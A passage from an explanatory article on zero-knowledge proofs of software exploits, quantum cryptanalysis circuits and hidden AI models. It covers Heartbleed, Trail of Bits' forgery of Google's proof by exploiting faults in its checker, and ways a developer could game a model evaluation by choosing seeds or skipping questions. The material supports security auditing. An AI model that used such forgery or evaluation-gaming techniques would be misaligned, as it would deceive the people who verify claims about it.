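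Compiling PaperView, the imaginary document viewer, for a zkVM produces a different file from the one its customers run, and the new file may arrange memory differently. A memory flaw might therefore crash one and not the other. The prover can instead simulate the customers' processor inside the zkVM and run the original file there, but each original instruction then takes many zkVM instructions.

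### Cheesecloth

Cheesecloth, from the research company Galois and Columbia University, produces proofs about flaws in ordinary software. *Cheesecloth* (2023) is motivated by the problem that telling the public about a flaw puts users at risk, while telling only the vendor lets the vendor ignore it. The tool translates C, C++ or Rust programs into instructions for a simple imaginary processor and generates the proof circuit. The prover and the verifier both generate the circuit from the agreed program, without using the exploit, so the circuit's shape can't depend on the secret input.

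To prove a memory error, Cheesecloth tracks which memory the program may use. A program normally reserves a block of memory, uses it and releases it. The equations set a flag if the program touches memory outside its blocks, uses a block after releasing it, releases it twice or reads it before writing anything there. An ordinary run can miss such an error because a stray write may land in another block the program is allowed to use. Cheesecloth therefore lets the prover choose where to put each block so that the error shows.

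This freedom could let her fake an error by putting two blocks in the same place and releasing one. To prevent this, Cheesecloth divides memory in advance into regions that can't overlap, and marks each region while it is in use. The prover also commits at the start to the secret address where the error will happen, so the equations only have to track that address.

Secrecy is harder to express because a leak involves two possible runs. If changing only Alice's password changes what Bob receives, the program has leaked information about the password. Proving both runs would double the work, so Cheesecloth uses one run and labels Alice's data as hers. Ordinary tracking tools label anything her password touches as possibly secret, but this would produce false proofs. For instance, her password multiplied by zero is always zero and reveals nothing. Cheesecloth keeps Alice's label only while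 the program copies the data. Once the program calculates with secret data or makes a decision based on it, Cheesecloth labels the affected data "unknown", which never counts as a leak. The method therefore can't prove some real leaks, but it doesn't report false ones. For Heartbleed, its circuit was 30.6% smaller than one for proving two runs.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014. A client could send a short message, claim that it was longer, and ask the server to send it back. The server didn't check the claimed length and filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords and keys. In the Cheesecloth proof, one user logs in publicly, and a secret request then makes the server send that user's password over a different connection. The labels are in the functions that receive passwords and send data, so they don't reveal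 that the flaw is elsewhere in the code.

Cheesecloth shrinks the record most by starting the proof at the first step that depends on the secret input, since both sides can run the earlier steps openly. For OpenSSL this cut 25 million steps to 1.3 million. Cheesecloth also builds small circuits for particular stretches of code, because a circuit for an arbitrary step has to handle every possible instruction. It hides the order in which the run uses these circuits, since a visible order would lead an attacker to the flaw. The small circuits saved 41% of the multiplications for the smallest test program but only 6% for OpenSSL. Letting neighbouring steps share one memory record saved another 2 to 3%.

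The team tested three old flaws that vendors had already fixed. They included flaws in GRIT, which converts pictures for the Game Boy Advance, and in how FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, read GIF images.

| | GRIT | FFmpeg | OpenSSL (Heartbleed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions in the program | 3,000 | 24,000 | 340,000 |
| Steps in the run | 5,000 | 79,000 | 1.3 million |
| Multiplications in the circuit | 324 million | 8.4 billion | 160 billion |
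| Time | 2 min 42 s | 1 h 10 min | 23 h 41 min |
| Data exchanged | 416 MB | 10 GB | 203 GB |

*Cheesecloth* also gives slower figures for the Heartbleed proof, about 37 hours and 460 GB. All the tests ran on a machine with 128 processor cores. An ordinary processor can execute 1.3 million steps in about a millisecond, while the proof handled around 15 steps a second at best. That speed is acceptable for a serious flaw that takes weeks to patch, but exploits for large programs can take billions of steps.

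These proofs are interactive, so the prover and verifier both have to be online. A recording of the session wouldn't convince an outsider, although Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024) presents the tool as a way to prove flaws publicly. The prover would have to put the same equations into a non-interactive system to make a public proof. Cheesecloth can't handle programs that do several things in memory at once, which is a common source of security flaws. The verifier also has to trust about 34,000 lines of the project's code and the ordinary compiler it uses.

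In 2024 the team was trying to prove the existence of denial-of-service flaws, in which a small request keeps a server busy for a long time. James Parker, an engineer at Galois, said that proving a run of 10 trillion steps directly would take tens or even hundreds of years. At 15 steps a second, it would take about 20,000 years. The team's solution is symbolic execution, which calculates with symbols instead of particular values. For example, if a loop adds 2 to a number n a billion times, the result can be written in one line as n + 2 billion.

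### Exploits for real processors

Cheesecloth can show that a program has a memory error, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Green and colleagues set out to prove that complete exploits work, using the compiled program instead of its source code. Their equations describe the MSP430, a small chip that has only 27 instructions and is used in low-power devices.

The statement can be any condition on the processor's state during the run. For example, it can be that the program reached an address the verifier picked as a challenge, since an attacker who can send a program to any address can probably make it run her own code. It can also be that the program turned on the microphone when it should have been unable to. The team tested its tools on Microcorruption, a set of public hacking exercises that include common defences against memory attacks.

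The system proved 216 instructions a second, and each instruction added 119 KB to the proof. Proving an exploit of 50,000 instructions would take about four minutes and produce a 6 GB proof. The speed isn't directly comparable to Cheesecloth's, because the MSP430 is so simple. But these proofs are non-interactive, so a researcher could post one online for anyone to check.

Some exploits don't fit into such equations, and Green and colleagues leave them out. Spectre and Meltdown exploit how a processor speeds up its work internally, and Row Hammer depends on electrical effects in memory chips. Randomised defences cause a subtler problem. Many systems put programs at random places in memory so that attackers can't find them. If there are 256 possible places and an exploit works for only one, it will usually fail if the verifier picks the place. But a prover who works alone can keep trying until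 she gets the right place, then publish a valid proof of an exploit that succeeds once in 256 attempts.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, supported both projects. Cheesecloth was part of its SIEVE programme, and *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (Perez, Hennenfent and colleagues, 2021), an early presentation by Green's team, acknowledges DARPA funding.

Criminals could use such proofs too. People who sell exploits illegally also face Arrow's paradox, since buyers want to see an exploit before they pay for it. Green and colleagues answer that proofs would make these markets more trustworthy and easier to monitor, and wouldn't help anyone find or use an exploit. The second point is right, but a more trustworthy market will probably attract more buyers and sellers.

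### Smaller proofs and new targets

Most investment in zkVMs since then has come from blockchain projects, because blockchains need proofs that are small and quick to check. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh give typical proof sizes for computations with 1 to 17 million equations. A Groth16 proof takes 128 to 192 bytes, and a PLONK proof takes 480 to 624 bytes. Both systems need a setup phase that produces secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. STARKs don't need this setup, but their proofs take tens of kilobytes.

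The prover can split a longer run into pieces and prove each one separately. The prover then combines neighbouring proofs in pairs, by proving that both are valid and that the second piece starts where the first ended. Ten rounds of pairing reduce 1,024 proofs to one small proof, and many computers can share the work.

Producing the proofs still takes the most computation, and there is no reliable estimate of how much. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh don't rank systems by speed because the available studies don't test them on a common workload. A researcher who rented a proving service would also have to give it the exploit. Systems built for blockchains may not have had much testing of how well they hide the witness, because blockchains usually publish the transactions anyway.

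The same survey names exploit disclosure as a main application of zero-knowledge proofs. Smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain) suit it well because their code and balances are public, and every computer that runs the same transactions gets the same result. R could start from the public state at a certain moment, apply the researcher's secret transactions, and return yes if an account that had deposited 10 coins ended with 500. This would show the actual damage, which a crash can't. But contracts are often short, so if the researcher names the vulnerable one, an attacker has little code to search and can take the money within minutes of finding the flaw.

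Companies may also want to show whether a known vulnerability affects their products. *zkSBOM* describes how to do this without publishing the full list of a product's components, which would show attackers where to look. The supplier commits to the list, and a customer can then ask about a vulnerability and receive a proof that the product is or isn't affected. The commitment doesn't by itself prove that the original list was complete.

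By November 2026, no one had published a zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak or of a software flaw found by an AI model. Such a proof is possible in principle for software flaws, because the equations are the same whoever found the input. Anthropic's ledger already contains hashes of files that trigger flaws. For some of them, the company could prove that the hashed file crashes the named program, which would answer the complaint that the files might be empty. But it would have to name the program earlier than it does now, and flaws in large programs such as operating systems would be much harder to prove than Heartbleed.

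Proving that a jailbreak works is harder. R would have to run the whole language model on the secret prompt and check whether the answer was harmful, and an outsider usually doesn't have the model's weights.

### What a vendor can do with a proof

A valid proof doesn't oblige a vendor to act unless a contract or the rules of its bug bounty require it, but the vendor can no longer dismiss the report as possibly invented. Before acting, the vendor has to check that the hash in the statement matches a version it shipped, that the settings are realistic, and that the rule the exploit breaks matters. Green and colleagues warn that a valid proof of a badly chosen statement can be meaningless. For example, a researcher might prove that PaperView crashes when it reads a faulty settings file, even though only an administrator can edit that file.

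The vendor still can't repair the flaw. After the Heartbleed proof, it would know that some request leaks a password within 1.3 million steps, but not which of the 340,000 instructions to change. It could start its own search, switch off a suspicious feature or warn customers. To write a patch with confidence, it needs the input that triggers the flaw, and it will understand the flaw soon after receiving that input.

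Green and colleagues suggest that the vendor check the proof, agree on a reward and give the money to a third party, who pays the researcher when she delivers the exploit. If the statement being proved includes a commitment to the exploit, the third party can check that she delivers the right file. This helps when the two sides don't trust each other. A researcher who is willing to send the file straight away doesn't need a proof or a third party, because the maintainer can run the file. Curl's maintainer could have sorted the 45 reports he received from Anthropic faster with working test files than with proofs.

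Proofs are more useful for convincing people who should never receive the exploit, such as customers and regulators. Green and colleagues also propose them for old products that nobody maintains, where a public proof would warn users to stop using the software. Attackers would see the warning too, and many users would be slow to switch to other software. Green and colleagues suggest that users who can't switch could pay the researchers to write a patch.

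Even a careful statement helps an attacker a little. Suppose a researcher proves that PaperView 3.2 has a flaw and makes no claim about 3.1. An attacker may guess that the flaw is new and compare the two versions. If only 6,000 of the two million lines changed, he only has to read 0.3% of the code. The researcher could avoid giving this hint by proving that one of the two versions has the flaw without saying which, but then customers wouldn't know whether going back to 3.1 would protect them.

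The length of the run is another clue, because both Cheesecloth and Green's system publish a limit on it. If PaperView takes 70,000 steps to open a blank page and the limit is 79,000, the flaw must appear soon after the program starts to read the document. The researcher can hide this by adding useless steps. In Green's system, padding an exploit from 50,000 to 100,000 instructions would double the proving time to about eight minutes and the size of the proof to 12 GB.

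## Google's 2026 proof about hidden quantum circuits and its forgery

On 30 March 2026, a team led by Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new and dangerous result while keeping its details secret. The team had designed two quantum circuits, which are lists of instructions for a quantum computer, that would greatly reduce the computing resources needed to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that earlier proofs of this kind seem to have covered only vulnerabilities that others had already reported.

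No existing quantum computer can run the circuits, so the danger is in the future. But the usual practice of withholding a flaw until users have a patch doesn't fit this case well. Moving digital currencies to new cryptography will take years, and nobody can move coins whose owners have lost their keys. As many as 2.3 million bitcoins may be both dormant and vulnerable. If Google had published only a hash of the circuits, planning to reveal them once it was safe, it would therefore have had no obvious date for doing so.

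Google's researchers had published similar work in full before, including their best circuits for breaking RSA, another common form of cryptography. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney, a member of the team, recalls finding the new method about a year before his post and then meeting objections to publishing it. The proof was a compromise. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that they didn't simply announce the numbers because a digital currency's value depends partly on public confidence, so a frightening estimate without evidence could do harm by itself.

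### Adding points on a curve

Bitcoin and Ethereum use an elliptic curve called secp256k1. It is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where every result is a remainder after division by a 78-digit prime number. A rule called point addition combines two points into a third. For example, if the prime were 11, (3, 1) and (6, 5) would both be on the curve. The line through them has a slope of 4/3, which counts as 5 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 4. Their sum has x = 5² − 3 − 6 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, and a similar formula gives y = 0. A private key is a huge number k, and the matching public key is the result of adding together k copies of a fixed point. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work out k from the public key, but a large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Most of that algorithm's work is point addition.

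A quantum circuit for point addition lists the elementary operations, or gates, that turn two points into their sum. The two main measures of its size are the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of memory that each take hundreds of physical qubits, and their number determines how large a machine the attacker needs. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. These gates are resource-intensive on quantum hardware, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. If published estimates of these numbers are too high, the people who maintain digital currencies will think they have more time than they do.

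Earlier designs kept either the qubit count or the gate count low, but not both. One needed about 1,100 logical qubits for the whole attack but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed only about 200 million Toffoli gates but more than twice as many qubits. Google claimed that its circuits needed either 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates.

### The exact statement

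Those figures are for a complete attack, but the proofs cover a smaller claim. According to the appendix to Babbush and colleagues' paper, Google has two circuits with published SHA-256 hashes that correctly add points on secp256k1 for 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. Each circuit has its own proof. The first uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the second at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Each has at most 17 million operations in total. The Toffoli figures include a closely related gate and are averages over the 9,024 tests, because a circuit can skip some gates depending on the input.

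An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits. But point addition turns definite inputs into definite outputs, and the team restricted itself to a family of gates, which it calls kickmix circuits, that an ordinary computer can handle. The checking program, written in the language Rust, does four things with the secret circuit:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it along with the claimed limits.
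2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input, compares the answer with the correct sum and counts the gates.
4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or if the circuit exceeds a limit.

The team ran this program in SP1, a zkVM from Succinct Labs, to produce a proof that the program had finished without an error. SP1's basic proofs don't currently hide the secret input, so the team added a last step that wraps the result in a short Groth16 proof, which does hide it. Anyone who uses a zkVM for a hazardous secret needs to know this, because a proof without the last step could be valid and still leak information.

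The statement also reveals that the circuits use reversible versions of ordinary logic, and Babbush and colleagues write in the paper that the attack adds points in batches using tables. They considered these small disclosures acceptable because recent published designs use the same techniques.

### From one addition to a nine-minute attack

The step from the proved statement to the announced figures is a calculation that readers can repeat. Shor's algorithm needs 512 point additions for this curve if it handles one bit at a time. Handling w bits at once reduces the number of additions, but each one then needs a table with 2ʷ entries. The total number of Toffoli gates is

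(A + 3 × 2ʷ) × (512/w − 4),

where A is the number of gates in one addition. The 4 stands for one addition that a table lookup replaces and three that the attacker can skip by doing more work on an ordinary computer. Babbush and colleagues find that w = 16 is best, which gives 28 additions with 196,608 gates each for the tables. For the second circuit the total is (2,100,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 64 million, and for the first it is about 81 million. The announced limits of 70 and 90 million leave some room for smaller costs. The attack also needs 16 extra qubits, so the totals are 1,441 and 1,191.

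The running time depends on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to react and each Toffoli gate takes 50% longer than that, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The attacker can do half of the work before she knows the public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, and an attacker who finds the key in that time could redirect the money. Some other designs for quantum computers are at least 100 times slower, and on those the same work would take about 30 hours.

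The proof also doesn't cover the estimate that the attack needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The estimate assumes that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit connects to four neighbours. Companies have achieved such error rates on small devices, but Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that nobody has demonstrated them across half a million qubits.

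Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic software, also notes that the proof doesn't cover the steps of the attack that surround the 28 additions, so it would still hold if those steps contained a mistake. The steps are well known, so this is a small gap for specialists, but anyone who reads "nine minutes" in a headline and hears that Google proved it would be badly misled. The more serious complaint is that outsiders can confirm only what Google chose to state. If the circuit were published, they could look for improvements and learn whether a slightly different design needs even fewer resources.

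### What 9,024 tests can show

Point addition has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the program tests a random sample. A circuit that gives wrong answers for a fraction p of all inputs passes 9,024 independent random tests with probability (1 − p)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests | Average attempts before a pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4 in 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
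| 0.3% | 1.7 in a trillion | 600 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 41% | 2.5 |

The last column matters because Google's program derives the tests from the circuit itself, as in the Fiat-Shamir method, so the prover can make attempts in private. If a verifier chose the inputs in a live test, 1,375 would be enough to catch a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs, with a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. With Google's method, a prover whose circuit fails can add two operations that cancel each other out. The circuit still computes the same thing, but its bytes are different, so the program derives a new set of tests.

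A prover whose circuits were wrong 0.1% of the time would need about 8,300 attempts to pass, which is feasible, and most failures would show up early in the run. If the circuits were wrong 1% of the time, passing would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ years even at a trillion attempts a second. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the circuits are right at least 99% of the time, which is all that Babbush and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show that they are right 99.9% of the time.

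A circuit that is correct on 99% of inputs is accurate enough to break keys. Shor's algorithm works on many inputs at once, and Babbush and colleagues explain that if 1% of the values are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. An attacker can check any key she obtains against the public key and run the algorithm again if it is wrong. Symbolic Software objects that the paper doesn't spell out how errors build up over 28 additions. The 28 error rates add up to at most 28%, so by the same rule most runs would still succeed if the points that arise during the attack resemble the random ones in the tests.

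The same sample would be unsuitable for testing a claim that something never goes wrong. For example, an AI model that gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000 would have a 41% chance of passing 9,024 random tests at the first attempt. If it failed, its developer could easily find a harmless change that made it pass.

### A forged proof with no Toffoli gates

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had exploited faults in Google's checking program, not made a breakthrough in quantum computing. Gidney credits Keegan Ryan with finding the faults.

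| Claimed upper limit | Google, few qubits | Google, few gates | Trail of Bits, forged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

The forged claim is false because the circuit behind it contains 5,980,691 Toffoli gates. A specialist would have been suspicious at once, because point addition requires multiplication, and the gates that Google's program didn't count as Toffoli gates can't multiply two unknown bits. But Ryan could have chosen any limit. A claim of 1.9 million Toffoli gates would have looked like a plausible improvement on Google's work, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the forgery.

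The first fault was that the program didn't check whether the secret circuit was in a valid format. Each operation has a code for its type, and there are 18 valid codes. The program read the code twice, once to decide whether to count the operation and once to carry it out. Some invalid codes caused it to carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. Google probably left out the check to save time, since running it millions of times would make a proof take much longer to generate.

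The second fault was that Google's program didn't check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. A circuit that used the same qubit for both inputs and the output could erase it. Quantum gates can't do this because they have to be reversible, which means that their inputs can be worked out from their outputs. A bit that has been erased to 0 could have been either 0 or 1 before. A real quantum circuit must therefore clear its temporary results by undoing the calculations that produced them, which takes extra gates or qubits. A circuit that erased them instead could avoid these extras, and the program would accept an ordinary calculation that no quantum computer could run.

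Even with these two faults to exploit, the forgery took considerable work, because Ryan's circuit still had to add points correctly on all 9,024 inputs and stay under the qubit limit. His first working version used 1,288 qubits, 113 too many to beat Google's smaller circuit. He cut the extra qubits by combining two published methods for division, so that numbers that shrink during the calculation share memory with numbers that grow. Doing this division reversibly would take about 512 more qubits, which Ryan could leave out only because the program let him erase information.

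SP1 and Groth16 worked as intended. The forged proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret input. But the program accepted inputs it should have rejected, so its acceptance didn't prove what Google said it did. In the terms used earlier, the public test R was wrong, which cryptography can't correct.

### Google's patch

Google corrected the program and published new proofs. In a note with the revised paper, which appeared on 15 April, Babbush and colleagues say that it fixes a software bug that had undermined the proof's soundness. The new proofs have the same limits on qubits, gates and operations as the old ones. This is good evidence that Google's circuits never relied on the two faults, because the corrected program would have rejected circuits that did. Trail of Bits also writes that the scientific claims are unaffected, and in June a researcher in France independently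 published circuits of similar size.

The revision changed the hashes of both circuits because the first version of the program hashed its own internal copy of each circuit, while the second hashes the original file. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits are identical and that the old program can still verify the old hashes. But someone who has only the old and new hashes can't tell whether they belong to the same circuit. Google could have settled this with a small additional proof that one secret file produces both hashes.

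Trail of Bits says it found the faults only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and instructions for making proofs. If Google had published the proofs with a vague description of the checking program, the faults would still have been there, and a dishonest rival might have found them first.

### Faults in the zkVM itself

Even a perfect checking program is of little use if the zkVM lets a prover lie about how the program ran. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a fault of this kind in six proof systems, including the zkVMs Jolt and Nexus but not SP1. These systems sometimes left part of the public claim out of the hash that produces the random challenge. The same mistake breaks Schnorr's protocol, and here it let a cheater prove something mathematically impossible.

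Other faults are in the equations that describe the processor. The testing tool BEAK, from *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, looks for them in six zkVMs, including SP1. For example, the processor stores −1 as 4,095 in certain instructions, and the zkVM OpenVM splits this number into two pieces, 255 and 15, where 4,095 = 255 + 15 × 256. OpenVM lacked the equation that should force the second piece to be less than 16, so a prover could use 31 instead, which gives 8,191, and the zkVM would carry on with the wrong number. One of the processor's registers must also always contain zero, and three of the six zkVMs had separately failed to enforce this.

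Ordinary testing rarely finds such faults, because an honest run gives the right answer and satisfies all the equations. BEAK deliberately changes the record of a run and checks whether the zkVM's verifier still accepts it. The team collected 37 known bugs to test it. In 28 of them, the equations were too weak, which a dishonest prover could exploit. In the other nine, the zkVM gave a wrong result or crashed during an honest run. BEAK found 25 of the 37, compared with five for the best earlier tool. The 14 new bugs it discovered are also a mixture, and some only cause crashes.

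None of the new bugs was in SP1, but this is weak evidence that SP1 is sound. Nine of the 37 known bugs were in SP1, and BEAK found only two of those. Some of the bugs it missed are in the part of SP1 that combines many small proofs into one, which Google's proofs also use. Companies rely on SP1 to protect more than $5.5 billion, which gives people a strong incentive to look for bugs, though some would use a bug to steal the money instead of reporting it.

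### How to judge such a proof

Checking that a proof is mathematically valid takes very little time, and both Google's original proofs and the forgery would have passed. A verifier who intends to act on a proof has to do more than that:

1. **Read the statement.** She should compare the exact statement with the announcement, and mark which claims are proved, which follow by calculation and which are estimates. Google's statement covers one point addition and says nothing about minutes or physical qubits. She should also ask a specialist whether the claim is possible at all.
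2. **Audit the checking program.** It should reject badly formed input, count everything that it is supposed to count and enforce every rule that the real object would have to obey. The auditor also has to work out how many private attempts a prover could make. An attempt to forge a proof is an especially good test, and a prover can pay for one before publishing.
3. **Identify the compiled version.** A proof comes with a verification key, which is a short fingerprint of the compiled program. The verifier should build the program from its published source and check that she gets the same key.
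4. **Check the proof system and its setup.** She needs to know which version of the zkVM produced the proof, whether that version has known faults, and who carried out the setup.

The third step would have been important in April. The original Google program's key begins with 00ca4a, and the corrected program's key begins with 005e28. The forged proof has the original key, so a verifier who still accepts that key will accept the forgery. Since anyone can use the original program to forge proofs, a proof with its key is no longer good evidence for anyone's circuit, including Google's.

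Reading the source code isn't enough for this step either, because Rust doesn't define what happens when a program that skips the check for invalid codes encounters one. Ryan had to disassemble the compiled file to find out. An auditor who read only the source might have noticed the missing check without realising that it allowed someone to hide gates.

Groth16 needs a setup with secret numbers that could be used to forge proofs. Organisers usually divide these numbers among many people, so that nobody can forge proofs with them if at least one person deletes their share. A verifier can look up who took part. Mistakes at this level have happened before. In 2018, the developers of the digital currency Zcash learned of a flaw in its original proof system that would have let someone create unlimited money undetected.

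Google's proofs use Groth16, which itself relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge a proof about it. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that no such machine exists. A copy of the proofs reliably dated to 2026 would remain useful even after someone builds one, because the copy would predate the machine.

Few people who receive a proof can carry out all four steps themselves. Most will rely on someone else's audit, which is reasonable, but they are then trusting auditors and programmers instead of specialists in quantum computing. How much checking they need depends on what they plan to do. Symbolic Software considers Google's evidence strong but inconclusive, and still advises all its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. The clients will have adopted larger keys and done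 extra engineering earlier than necessary if the warning is premature. If they wait and the warning is right, attackers may be able to forge their signatures and read messages recorded years earlier.

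## Proving facts about a hidden model or training run

A sound checking program is just as important when the secret is an AI model, but the computation is far larger. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's secret model scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer won't hand over the weights, and publishing the questions would help people who might misuse them. Or suppose a developer claims that a secret training method saves most of the usual computing power. In 2026 it became practical to prove what a large model answered, but proving how such a model was trained still takes far too much computation.

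### From committed weights to a score

A proof of a score has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, W. It also fixes everything else that affects the result, such as the instructions before each question, the number of attempts and the grading program.
2. The test's owner publishes a commitment to the questions and the answer key, and then gives the developer the questions.
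3. For each question qᵢ, the developer proves that the answer is aᵢ = F(W, qᵢ, sᵢ). F is a public description of how the model computes, and sᵢ is a random seed, which settles the choice when several next words are likely.
4. The developer proves that the grades of all the answers add up to the stated total, or to less than an agreed limit.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor picks the questions. As with the secret file-compression program, this order keeps the developer from preparing for the test. The developer must also commit to the model's instructions before the questions are picked, because hidden instructions could contain the answers.

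The developer also mustn't choose the seeds. If a model gets a question right half the time, a developer that could try ten seeds and pick one would get the result it wanted 99.9% of the time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a number the client supplies. Any question without a valid proof should count against the developer, which could otherwise skip inconvenient questions.

This procedure can hide the test from the public but not from the developer, which has to run the model on the questions. Hiding the test from both requires another tool, such as an enclave.

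In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to certify a private model's score. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) still describes such proofs as prohibitive and uses enclaves instead. The newest proof systems weaken that objection for proofs about a model's answers, but not for proofs about its training.

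### Sums, rounding and lookups

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a proof circuit with one equation per multiplication would be enormous. But every entry of the result is a sum of products, and a method from the early 1990s called **sum-check** can verify a huge sum with very little computation.

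For example, let f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y. The prover claims that f(0, 0), f(0, 1), f(1, 0) and f(1, 1) add up to 9.

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The formula gives 36, so the prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends f(5, y) = 16y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
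4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, and the formula gives 58. She checks that f(5, 3) is also 58.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly expose the lie. A sum with a billion terms needs only 30 rounds, after which the verifier needs the value of f at one random point. For a matrix product, the verifier can compute this from one value derived from each matrix, and the prover can show that each value agrees with the commitment to its matrix.

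Rounding causes a different problem. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If numbers keep three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Solberg notes that the order varies with the software and with how many requests the computer handles at once. A small rounding difference can change one word and therefore everything the model writes after it.

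Provers avoid this by building an integer version of the model with exact rounding rules. To show that 437 rounds to 44 tens, the prover writes 437 + 5 = 44 × 10 + 2 and shows that the remainder, 2, is between 0 and 9. A model needs billions of these checks. The integer version also differs slightly from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (weights), picks the same next word fragment as the original 86.3% of the time. It scores 81.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the original scores 83.2%.

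Some steps are neither sums nor products, such as the exponentials a model uses to calculate how much attention to give each earlier word. Writing an exponential as additions and multiplications would take many equations. With a **lookup argument**, both sides instead agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair the model used is in the table.

Suppose the table contains 2, 4 and 9, and the model used 4, 9 and 4. The prover states how often each entry occurs, and the verifier checks at a random t that

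1/(t − 4) + 1/(t − 9) + 1/(t − 4) = 2/(t − 4) + 1/(t − 9).

If the model had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(t − 5), and nothing on the right would match it. But this check can fail when the arithmetic uses remainders. If the remainders are from division by 23, a cheater could use the wrong value 23 times, which would add 23/(t − 5), and that counts as zero. Solberg's system divides by a prime of about 2.1 billion and makes 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). He therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime, so that no wrong value can be repeated enough times to cancel out.

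### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for proving the output of large language models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), it takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The proof takes up only 183 kB, and checking it takes 2.4 seconds. The 2025 system of Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, runs on an ordinary processor and proves GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds.

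Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The proofs hide the weights. Solberg's Sable, also from November, produces proofs for longer texts on a smaller model.

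| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 400 billion (17 billion per token) | 32 billion |
| Tokens in the test | 2,048 | 24 texts of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | A100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Time per token | 392 ms | 9 ms | 23 ms |
| Size of one proof | 0.18 MB (7-billion model) | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes | Yes | No |

Newer hardware explains part of the improvement over zkLLM. VerInf, an earlier system, is a closer comparison. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Maverick model, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for a different model but hasn't published its code. The company labels its own benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge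 proofs over inference*.

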